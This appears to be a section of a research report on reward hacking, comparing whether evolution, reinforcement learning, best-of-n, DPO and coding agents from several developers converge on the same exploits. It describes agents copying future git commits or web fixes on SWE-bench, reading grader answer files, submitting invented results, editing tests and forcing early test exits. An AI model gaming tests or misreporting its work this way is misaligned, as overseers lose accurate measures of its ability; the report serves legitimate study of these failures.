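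Ha's falling walker is poor evidence of what TRPO or PPO would do with a body that could grow, because his optimiser is a close relative of the evolution strategy in that comparison. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) describes a learned policy as the product of both the environment and the algorithm, and remarks that researchers know much less about the effect of the environment. The pairs in this section differ in both, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

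### Is reward hacking specific to one kind of algorithm?

Dharna and colleagues conclude from the sliding humanoid and the elbow-walking robot that reinforcement learning and evolution "routinely discover similar exploits". They take this as support for the view that creativity and even mischief are the rule among AI agents. Elsewhere they argue that any system that maximises an objective can game it. One of their examples is CycleGAN, a pair of image-translating networks that used neither evolution nor reinforcement learning. It had to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again, and it encoded the details of each photograph in the map as a faint pattern that people couldn't see.

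The claim that reward hacking isn't limited to one kind of algorithm is well supported, because it needs only one clear case from each family. Sims's creatures are enough for evolution, and the hide-and-seek agents are enough for reinforcement learning. The word "routinely" needs more evidence, because striking anecdotes can't show how often something happens. The walking robots are also an awkward example, because PPGA borrows from evolution and the gaits may not be exploits at all.

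The exploits in each pair in this section are also only similar in kind and don't come from the same bug. They suggest that some mistakes are easy to make when scoring movement, such as rewarding speed without checking where the energy came from. They can't show that a particular task has a flaw that most optimisers would find. They also don't answer the question Lehman (2019) raised in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, which is whether evolutionary methods create different safety problems from the rest of machine learning because they don't formally follow gradients and some have no fixed objective to maximise.

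## Do different ways of training on a learned reward model exploit it in the same way?

Language models allow a cleaner comparison of optimisers than simulated robots and creatures do. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. The reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Researchers can keep the reward model fixed and change only the optimiser that maximises its score.

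Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling can both optimise a language model's outputs against a learned reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. In theory, all three methods aim at much the same result, though they look unrelated.

### The optimum behind all three methods

Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given question, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability after training, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training tries to maximise

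$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of answers has moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. To find the best possible $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

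If we substitute this for $r(y)$ in the first formula, it becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. The ideal result of training is therefore the starting distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward and then rescaled.

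DPO comes from the same equation. When we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same question, the $\beta\log Z$ terms cancel, so the difference depends only on how much more or less likely each answer has become since the start of training. DPO therefore adjusts the language model until these changes in probability predict which answers people preferred. If the comparisons covered every possible answer, it would arrive at $\pi^*$ without a separate reward model.

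Best-of-n sampling also reweights the starting distribution. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. For $y$ to be selected, one of the n draws must produce it and the other n − 1 must all score lower. If ties are rare, the probability of this is about $n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_0(y)$. The starting probability is again multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, here $n\,F(y)^{n-1}$ instead of an exponential.

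In the earlier example, an exploit appears once in a thousand answers, and best-of-1000 has a 63 percent chance of finding it. If the exploit scores one point more than every other answer, ideal reinforcement learning returns it 13 percent of the time when $\beta$ is 0.2 and 96 percent when $\beta$ is 0.1. Like best-of-n, ideal reinforcement learning can't produce an answer that the original model had no chance of giving.

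Methods that share a starting model, a set of human comparisons and an optimum are much less independent than evolution and reinforcement learning in separate simulators. The theory roughly predicts that they will find the same exploit. But the theory describes an ideal end point, and real training may stop before reaching it or settle somewhere else.

### How far the score can rise before the answers get worse

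To measure an exploit, researchers need a second score for what people actually want, but having people rate enough answers would be slow and expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used those choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model, whose score represented the intended goal.

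At first the gold score and the objective rose together. With further optimisation the gold score peaked and fell while the objective kept rising, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. Two formulas in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, fitted the gold score well, and each method had its own values of the coefficients $a$ and $b$.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
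|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(a - b\,d)$ | $d(a - b\log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Height of the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which all the gain has gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is $a - 2bd$ for best-of-n and $a - b - b\log d$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so language models could move further from their starting point before their answers got worse.

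Best-of-n moves away from the starting model slowly as n grows. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.91 for best-of-1000, so $d$, the square root of the divergence, is 2.43. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where $d$ is 3.16. Drawing sixty times as many answers increased $d$ by only 30 percent. If $b$ is a fifth of $a$, the gold score peaks at $d$ = 2.5, or about best-of-1,400, so a researcher looking for exploits who stopped at 1,000 draws would see no decline.

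Nothing comparable slows reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew steadily. The answers also improved, and later got worse, at much larger KL divergences than with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because a model can change in ways that affect neither score. When they plotted the gold score against the objective instead, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher gold score before declining.

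One question from the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the small model scored "a sponge" highest, which is correct. Out of 100, the highest-scoring answer was "a tornado", which the small model scored above the sponge and the gold model scored below zero. Out of 30,000, it was "a pothole". The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it had errors too, and the experiment couldn't count an exploit that both models scored too highly.

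The gold score peaked, and overoptimisation began, at almost the same KL divergence for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters as for one with 6 billion. This suggests that the turning point depends mainly on the reward model, although two sizes are a small sample.

Gao and colleagues think that the gold score fell mainly because optimisation led to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its predictions were no longer reliable. Random errors alone would not explain the decline. If the objective were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher objective would always mean a higher expected gold score. If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, each extra point on the objective would raise the expected gold score by half a point.

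Almost all of their reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. With $\beta$ at zero, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring answer. The curve therefore describes the route towards that policy, and the formula for $\pi^*$ implies very little about that route. When they added a penalty, it didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence and acted like stopping the training early. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

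### A comparison from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) compared two optimisers on the same reward models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. For each of 128 test questions, they sampled 8,192 answers from a language model. They applied best-of-n to these answers and separately reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to imitate ideal reinforcement learning.

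The best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$ under both methods as $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, increased from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, this formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation with best-of-n and 99.1 percent with reweighting. For the largest, the figures were 97.2 and 97.0 percent.

The comparison is well controlled, but it gave the optimisers little room to differ. Both chose from the same 8,192 answers using the same scores, and neither changed the language model. With real reinforcement learning, answers that weren't in the pool could have become common.

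Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every optimiser. In a simplified model where gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a method with a KL divergence of at most $K$ can't raise the gold score by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Moving further from the starting model stops helping once $K$ exceeds the second term, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to pick out better answers. Two optimisers can therefore hit the same ceiling because they rely on the same data. The ceiling applies only to genuine improvement, and optimisers that reach it could still go on to exploit the reward model in different ways.

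### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO and its relatives never query a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods still overoptimise, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which penalise wrong predictions differently. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 judged whether the summaries were better than the ones in the dataset.

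With all three methods, quality followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, the models peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to overoptimisation, and with the largest model its quality showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape they found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. We therefore can't identify the kind of optimiser from the shape of the curve, and the shape is even weaker evidence about which exploit the optimiser found.

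Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the similar curves have different causes. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces new answers and the reward model scores some of them wrongly. DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, which barely constrain the probabilities of other answers. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and in the data one person prefers the first to the second while another prefers the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of the first two answers by the same factor. If those two started out equally likely, a model that gives each of them half the probability satisfies this, and so does one that gives nearly all of it to the third answer, which nobody rated.

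They checked this with a small artificial task in which a network chose one of three actions at each step. After training on a single preference between two sequences of actions, all three methods gave substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data. No optimiser had searched those sequences for a high score, so it is debatable whether this is reward hacking in this report's sense. The decline in quality looks the same as in reinforcement learning, but at least part of it may come from sequences missing from the data, which reinforcement learning would have explored and scored.

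### Longer answers

Answer length is a better test of whether optimisers find the same exploit, because researchers can measure it directly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of technical answers, in which the one with more upvotes is labelled as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and worse replies. To separate the effect of length from everything else, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group.

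| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens (word fragments) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average length of the longest of 8 original answers | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Correlation of length and reward among 8 answers to one question | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the higher reward came from longer answers. The correlations in the last row suggest that best-of-8 would favour long answers too, since it picks the answer with the highest reward from such a group. This evidence is indirect, but it comes from the same reward models that PPO exploited. Best-of-8 still could not have matched PPO's average answer length on WebGPT, which was much greater than the average length of the longest answer in eight.

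Other work has found the length exploit under DPO. Rafailov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which answers grew longer throughout DPO training but stopped improving after a certain point. In their own experiments, length explained more of what DPO had learned in small models than in large ones. When they added a correction for length, overoptimisation continued and may even have got worse. Similarly, the agent in Road Runner found another way of dying when its usual one was blocked.

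The methods share a likely source for this exploit, their preference data, as well as its mechanism. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56 percent of the WebGPT pairs, 60 percent of the Stack pairs and 63 percent of the RLCD pairs. That modest imbalance affects both reward models and DPO. Wang and colleagues attribute such exploits to compression. They argue that when a reward model reduces many qualities to one number, simple features such as length survive better than subtle ones such as truthfulness. This explanation fits the evidence on length, but it would fit many other simple features equally well.

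Singhal and colleagues also tested whether the optimiser or the reward model was responsible for the longer answers. They tried a stronger KL penalty, a penalty on length, a rescaled reward and a rule that left out long answers. Some runs failed to learn, and every run that succeeded still produced longer answers than at the start. Changing the data worked better on Stack. When they balanced the comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often, PPO's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and a simulated panel of judges preferred them to those from standard PPO 57 percent of the time. The same treatment failed on RLCD, where the correlation between length and reward barely changed.

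Some of the extra length may not be an exploit, because a longer answer can be more informative. When Singhal and colleagues rewarded PPO for length alone, simulated judges preferred its answers to the original model's 56 percent of the time on WebGPT, close to the 58 percent for the normal reward. The judges were language models, which may favour length themselves. But length can't fully explain their preference, because PPO's length-only answers averaged 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of the time.

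### Errors that several reward models share

Two optimisers can find the same exploit because of a quirk in one reward model. To find out how common such quirks are, researchers have to vary the reward model instead of the optimiser. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, by pretraining five copies from different random starting points and fine-tuning each copy five times on the same preferences.

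The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they disagreed about optimised answers. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for assistant replies. Other reward models also scored a winning answer lower than the model that had picked it did, particularly if they came from a different pretraining run. The disagreements grew as reinforcement learning went on. Both best-of-n and reinforcement learning had found answers that one reward model scored higher than other, similarly accurate models did.

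This suggests optimising against several reward models at once as a defence. If five models score an answer at 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1, the mean is 0 and the median is −1, so one model's mistaken 4 no longer gives the answer a high reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles beat single reward models under both optimisers, and that ensembles of models from different pretraining runs worked best. But taking the mean or median doesn't remove a mistake that all five models share.

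Several exploits survived because the models in an ensemble shared the same errors. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality. Assistant replies relied on formulaic layouts. In one example, every model in an ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. These errors probably come from the preference data or from what the models had in common in pretraining, since changing the random seeds didn't remove them. Later researchers have looked for ensembles that need less computing power, and *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one in which several scoring layers share a single network. Based on the evidence from Eisenstein and colleagues, sharing a network probably also makes shared errors more likely.

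An exploit that appears under several optimisers with one reward model could therefore be a quirk of that model or an error that other reward models share. A quirk becomes much less likely if the exploit also appears with reward models from separate pretraining runs. Using reinforcement learning, best-of-n and DPO on the same comparisons can't check for this.

### Every story ends in a wedding

Strong optimisation can lead to the same exploit from many starting points. Dharna and colleagues recount that Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI once overtrained a language model against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the model turned every story into a wedding party. The story usually moved plausibly from its opening to the wedding, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

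This is how the shared optimum behaves when $\beta$ is close to zero and one subject scores higher than all others. Dividing a small reward advantage by a very small $\beta$ produces an enormous advantage in probability, so the opening of the story hardly matters. Best-of-n with a few hundred draws might well have missed the exploit for many openings. If the starting model rarely ends a shipwreck story with a wedding, the highest-scoring draw probably has some other happy ending, such as a rescue. Nobody has reported running that comparison.

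Dharna and colleagues suggest that training settled on weddings because the people who rated the texts consistently judged wedding stories to be very positive. Christiano's explanation is that a weak predictor of sentiment is more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The difference matters for convergence because, if the ratings were responsible, other reward models trained on them should favour weddings too. If the predictor was too weak, a stronger one might rate a rescue just as highly. The evidence doesn't settle this, because it comes from one reward model, one optimiser and test openings drawn only from fiction.

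### An evolutionary search that fooled its judge

All the optimisers so far in this section start from a language model and make its high-scoring answers more likely. Rainbow Teaming instead searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. It uses MAP-Elites, the evolutionary method behind the robot that walked on its elbows, to collect many kinds of attack. In the first version, a classifier estimated the probability that the model's answer was unsafe, and the search kept the prompts with the highest estimates.

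Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search found prompts that fooled the classifier as well as the target. The prompts were so unusual that the classifier began to label safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled with attacks that scored well but didn't work. A controlled test in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) is consistent with this account. A version of the search guided by a classifier's score quickly pushed that score towards its maximum, but did worse than the standard version when GPT-4 judged whether the attacks had succeeded.

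This is useful evidence because the shared optimum can't explain it. The search had no KL penalty and didn't train the target, but it also found inputs that a learned scorer misjudged. However, this shows only the same general kind of failure as in reinforcement learning. No one ran both methods against the same classifier, so we don't know whether reinforcement learning would have found the same strange prompts.

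To fix this, the researchers replaced the score with a judge that compares two answers and picks the more harmful one. Samvelyan reports that this judge was harder to fool. One advantage is that a comparison has no maximum score, whereas a search guided by a score has little left to gain once its prompts are near the maximum. The same change might not have prevented the wedding parties. If a judge prefers the happier of two stories and is most confident about weddings, an optimiser that keeps winning comparisons will still produce wedding stories.

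## Do language-model agents from different developers find the same loopholes?

Most of the optimisers in the last section started from the same language model, which could by itself explain why they found the same exploits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and other companies train their models separately, so an exploit that several companies' models find needs another explanation. The evidence comes from agents, which are language models connected to software called a harness. The harness carries out the model's commands, such as opening a file or running a test, and returns the results to the model.

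Most of these tests don't train the model, so the only search is the model's own planning within a task, guided by habits from earlier training. The models also learned in broadly the same way, first by predicting text and then, in many cases, from rewards. When two of them find the same exploit, it is therefore more like two deep reinforcement-learning agents finding the same exploit in an Atari game than like reinforcement learning and evolution doing so.

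### Fixes from the future

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks made from real bugs in open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a bug and a copy of the project from before someone fixed it, and passes if the project's tests succeed after its changes. Most projects track their history with a program called Git, which records each change as a "commit". Reading old commits is a normal way to investigate a bug. But some copies of the projects also contained commits from after the starting point, including the official fix, so an agent could find the fix and copy it.

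In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular version of the benchmark, discovered agents searching the history in this way, according to the US standards agency NIST. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, then searched the logs of its own earlier tests, in which five models had each tried 498 tasks once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later commits, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. OpenAI's o3 cheated successfully twice by a different method, downloading newer versions of the code from the internet. The agents had internet access because they sometimes had to install software. NIST puts the rate of successful cheating of this kind at no less than 0.1 percent.

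Later models gained much more from the history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that in a multilingual version of the benchmark, the setup code had removed future commits only from the Python projects. The researchers ran eight models in the same harness on the 300 multilingual tasks, before and after removing the remaining future commits. None of the eight scored higher after the clean-up. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found a similar leak in SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of 731 harder tasks, and measured how far scores fell without it.

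| Model | Developer | Benchmark | Fall in score after the clean-up, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Multilingual | 8.0 |
| Kimi 2.6 | Moonshot AI | Multilingual | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | Alibaba | Multilingual | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | SWE-Bench-Pro | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | SWE-Bench-Pro | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | SWE-Bench-Pro | 3.32 |

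The largest falls amount to about 24 of the 300 multilingual tasks and 50 of the 731 in SWE-Bench-Pro. A fall in score is indirect evidence, since it doesn't show which runs copied a fix. *Claw-SWE-Bench* also ran each model only once before and once after the clean-up, so Qwen's fall of 2 points, or six tasks, could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain why all eight scores fell. If the clean-up had made no difference and each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of all eight falling would have been 1 in 256.

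This is a closer match than anything in the Atari or robot evidence. The tasks, the flaw and the harness were the same, and models from more than one company appear to have used the flaw, so it counts as the same bug under the grades of sameness set out earlier. Some models used it more than others, partly because not all of them searched for it. Gupta and colleagues found that Qwen models gained from the leak when the prompt told them to inspect the history.

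*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding model that tried, without prompting, to retrieve official fixes through Git commands, and notes that researchers had seen the same behaviour in another model, MiMo-v2-Flash. The *SWE-Master* team blocked these attempts throughout training and returned a warning each time. When they lifted the block for a test, the model's score fell slightly. They think the model had never learned to use the trick well, so its attempts were less successful than ordinary problem-solving.

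### Other ways to the same answer

Removing the history still leaves the fix on the internet. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, reports that after a clean-up, the agent tried to download the project from the code-sharing site GitHub and search that copy for the fix.

The preferred route also depends on what is available. Cursor, which makes a code editor, audited Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro and reported that the model found the fix on the public web in 57 percent of runs and in the local history in 9 percent. Superconductor, which also sells coding tools, found 49 contaminated runs on its own benchmark. The agent had gone beyond the local history in 12 of them, ten by Grok 4.5 and two by Composer 2.5.

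Copying a fix from the web and copying it from the commit history use the same mechanism, but they are separate bugs. Cutting off internet access prevents the first, and deleting later commits prevents the second. The companies' figures also come from different tasks and settings, so they can't show that Grok is more inclined to search online than Claude. Even within one benchmark, such comparisons can mislead if some models receive an extra clue. Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*, a secondhand account, reports that the start-up DataCurve caught Claude Opus reading fixes from the history, then retracted its own scores because its testers had leaked the answer to a model in the same way.

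CAISI's logs contain another likely case of several models using the same bug. In CVE-Bench, an agent must put a test server into a specified state to show that it can exploit a known vulnerability. The scoring system checks the server's state but not how the agent produced it. On CAISI's private set of 15 tasks, Claude Opus 4 and four OpenAI models sometimes produced the state without using the vulnerability. These successes clustered on particular tasks, and NIST writes that several tasks had loopholes that multiple models exploited. Four of the five models came from one developer, so this is weaker evidence than the SWE-bench history that models from different developers find the same loopholes.

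### Agreement on tricks that don't work

In the same logs, models converged even more widely on tricks that never succeeded. In Cybench, a set of security puzzles, the agent has to find a secret string. All 14 models that CAISI examined, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, tried to guess the string on at least one task, and some did so on most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, models from three of these developers edited the test files, but the scoring system restored the original files before grading. On CVE-Bench, seven models from four developers edited their local copy of the server's code, which had no effect on the real server.

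A flaw in these benchmarks can't explain this agreement, because the tricks earned nothing, so the tendency must have come from the models themselves. They may have trained on other tasks where guessing or editing a test did earn reward, or on text about people doing it, or they may have reasoned that they had little to lose by guessing. When the same models agree on a trick that does work, some of that agreement probably has the same origin, because shared habits can determine which loopholes several models try first.

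Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of the SWE-bench loophole itself, which users had discussed publicly by late 2025. Even without those discussions, any model trained on enough text about programming can search a project's history. Different companies can train their models on much of the same public text.

### Different shortcuts in the same tasks

Tests with several loopholes allow a more informative comparison, because models can choose which ones to exploit. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four developers, all dating from 2024 and 2025, a set of tasks that involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing damaged files. The prompt listed the available tools and gave the locations for finding the task and saving the result, but didn't mention exploits or monitoring.

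A grader that the agent could not access recomputed each answer, while a separate set of rules checked the log for exploits. An agent could therefore give a correct answer and still be counted as cheating. In one task, o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log file. It found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them, which took two commands instead of about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never loaded the model, and submitted invented figures with an empty file.

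Thaman sorted the exploits into six categories, four of which matter most here. *Leakage* means reading answers left near the task. *Sequence manipulation* means skipping required steps, often by inventing their results. *Tampering* means changing the code or settings that measure success. A *parser exploit* is an output that passes a superficial format check without containing the required content.

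| Models | Exploit rate | Most common exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6–0.8% | Leakage |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | Leakage, parser exploits |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | Sequence manipulation, parser exploits |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | Leakage, fitting answers to the visible checks |
| o1 | 6.8% | Sequence manipulation, tampering |
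| o3-mini | 7.1% | Sequence manipulation, parser exploits |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | Sequence manipulation, tampering |
| o3 | 11.8% | Tampering, sequence manipulation |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | Sequence manipulation, tampering |

The models' exploits differ, but not mainly by company. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data. V3's later training relied mostly on worked examples, and its few exploits resemble those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1-Zero was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, and its two most common exploits are the same as those of o1 and o4-mini. This fits the idea that training on rewards pushes models from different companies towards similar exploits. Thaman cautions that V3 and R1-Zero went through different training pipelines, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the difference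 between them.

The categories are too broad to show that two models used the same bug. Inventing a file and skipping a check both count as sequence manipulation, although they need different repairs. Some entries also rest on very few cases. Each model had 240 scored steps and 35 longer chains of tasks, so an exploit rate of 0.6 percent means about two episodes. Thaman manually checked 100 runs and found three false alarms and no missed exploits, but warns that the detection rules could miss new kinds of exploit.

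A model with a low exploit rate may have noticed a shortcut and done the work anyway. Thaman made versions of the tasks that required more work but left the same shortcuts available, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8 percent and R1-Zero's from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. The rise for Sonnet 4.5 alone could be chance, but the rise across all the models suggests that many of them will take a shortcut if the proper solution becomes difficult enough.

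Ability alone doesn't explain the differences either. In a study described by NIST, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of benchmarks that nobody could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. But in Thaman's tasks, which do have honest solutions, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5 percent, and used no exploits. The model o3 had a success rate of 87.9 percent but cheated in 11.8 percent of cases. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had already reported in 2025 that o3 engaged in reward hacking, and Thaman saw similar behaviour when o3 had to speed up code.

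The same repairs worked against many of the loopholes in the benchmark. Thaman checked steps more strictly, protected the files used for scoring, limited the agents' access to other files and varied the intermediate results. Together, these changes cut the average exploit rate across all the models from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed. No single repair had this effect, so the models were evidently using several weaknesses. Protecting the scoring files helped most, cutting exploits by 41.5 percent, and limiting file access cut them by 36.9 percent.

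### Planted loopholes

Some researchers plant loopholes so that they can tell exactly when a model uses one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to TextArena, a collection of text games. In some games, a hidden file contained the solution. In others, the agent could see the game's source code, which had a deliberate bug. In two-player games, the agent might find a file with its opponent's instructions, or one that let it insert text into what the opponent saw. The software automatically recorded any use of these loopholes.

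One experiment used the word-guessing game Wordle with a hidden solution file. Five models each played 20 sequences of ten games and remembered the earlier games in a sequence. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all opened the file, while Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never did. The three that cheated often needed several games to discover the file, and a model that had used it once almost always used it again. This is clear evidence that models from three companies found the same loophole, but the researchers had put the file where an agent could find it, so the result is weak evidence about how often models find the same accidental flaws.

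The two models that didn't cheat at Wordle both often exploited the planted bugs in a larger comparison of 12 models on 21 games, so they weren't generally honest or unobservant. Each model played five sequences of three games in every environment. The table gives the share of sequences in which some of the models used each loophole.

| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the game | Reading the opponent's instructions | Changing what the opponent sees |
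|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 28.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% | 2.9% |

All 12 models exploited the planted bugs, at rates between 8 and 50 percent. Their use of the other loopholes varied much more. Seven never changed what an opponent saw, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in almost a third of its sequences but had the lowest rate for the planted bugs. Testing with only one type of loophole would therefore rank the models quite differently depending on the type chosen. However, only five games had a planted bug, so each model's rate for those bugs comes from roughly 25 sequences.

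Roth and colleagues also varied the prompt. One version gave only the rules of the game, another told the model to follow them, and a third explicitly forbade hacking and unintended behaviour. Cheating became less common with each stricter prompt but didn't stop, even under the explicit ban. It became more common when the games were harder, as in Thaman's tasks.

### One flawed test and four starting models

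The studies so far compare finished models, and outsiders usually can't see how a company trained them. For *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) instead trained four smaller models themselves: Google's Gemma-3-12B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and two of Alibaba's coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. They trained all four on the same 1,461 difficult programming problems for 500 steps with the same policy-gradient method. The reward came mainly from passing a test that the researchers knew was flawed.

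The researchers tracked three ways of cheating this test. A program could stop the test early while reporting success (which they call an exit), include a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes, or return an object that registered as equal to any answer. They counted a submission as an exploit only if it contained one of these tricks, passed the flawed test and failed a stricter test on which none of the tricks worked. They later inspected 400 such submissions and confirmed that all of them were exploits.

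In one set of runs, the prompt described all three tricks and came in five versions, ranging from an invitation to cheat to a warning that only dangerous AI systems would do so. All four models learned to cheat under every version, although the prohibitions delayed cheating and made it somewhat less common. Almost all passing submissions were exploits, mainly the early exit.

In the other set, the prompt did not mention cheating. The models had first trained on artificial documents containing facts about the testing software, to imitate what a model might learn from public text. All four again learned to cheat, but their methods now differed. Gemma and Llama favoured the early exit, while Qwen-14B favoured the configuration file. Qwen-7B started using the early exit later and used it less. Both Qwen models also wrote expected answers directly into some of their programs, which was not one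 of the three tricks the study counted.

| | Tricks described in the prompt | Facts learned from documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Early exit | Early exit |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Early exit | Early exit |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Early exit | Configuration file |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Early exit | Early exit, later and less often |

All four models in the second set were trained with the same optimiser, tasks and flawed test, so their different choices must come from the starting models or from chance differences between training runs. Even the two Qwen models, which belong to the same family, preferred different tricks. The result resembles the Minecraft case, where the starting model affected whether reinforcement learning adopted a glitch.

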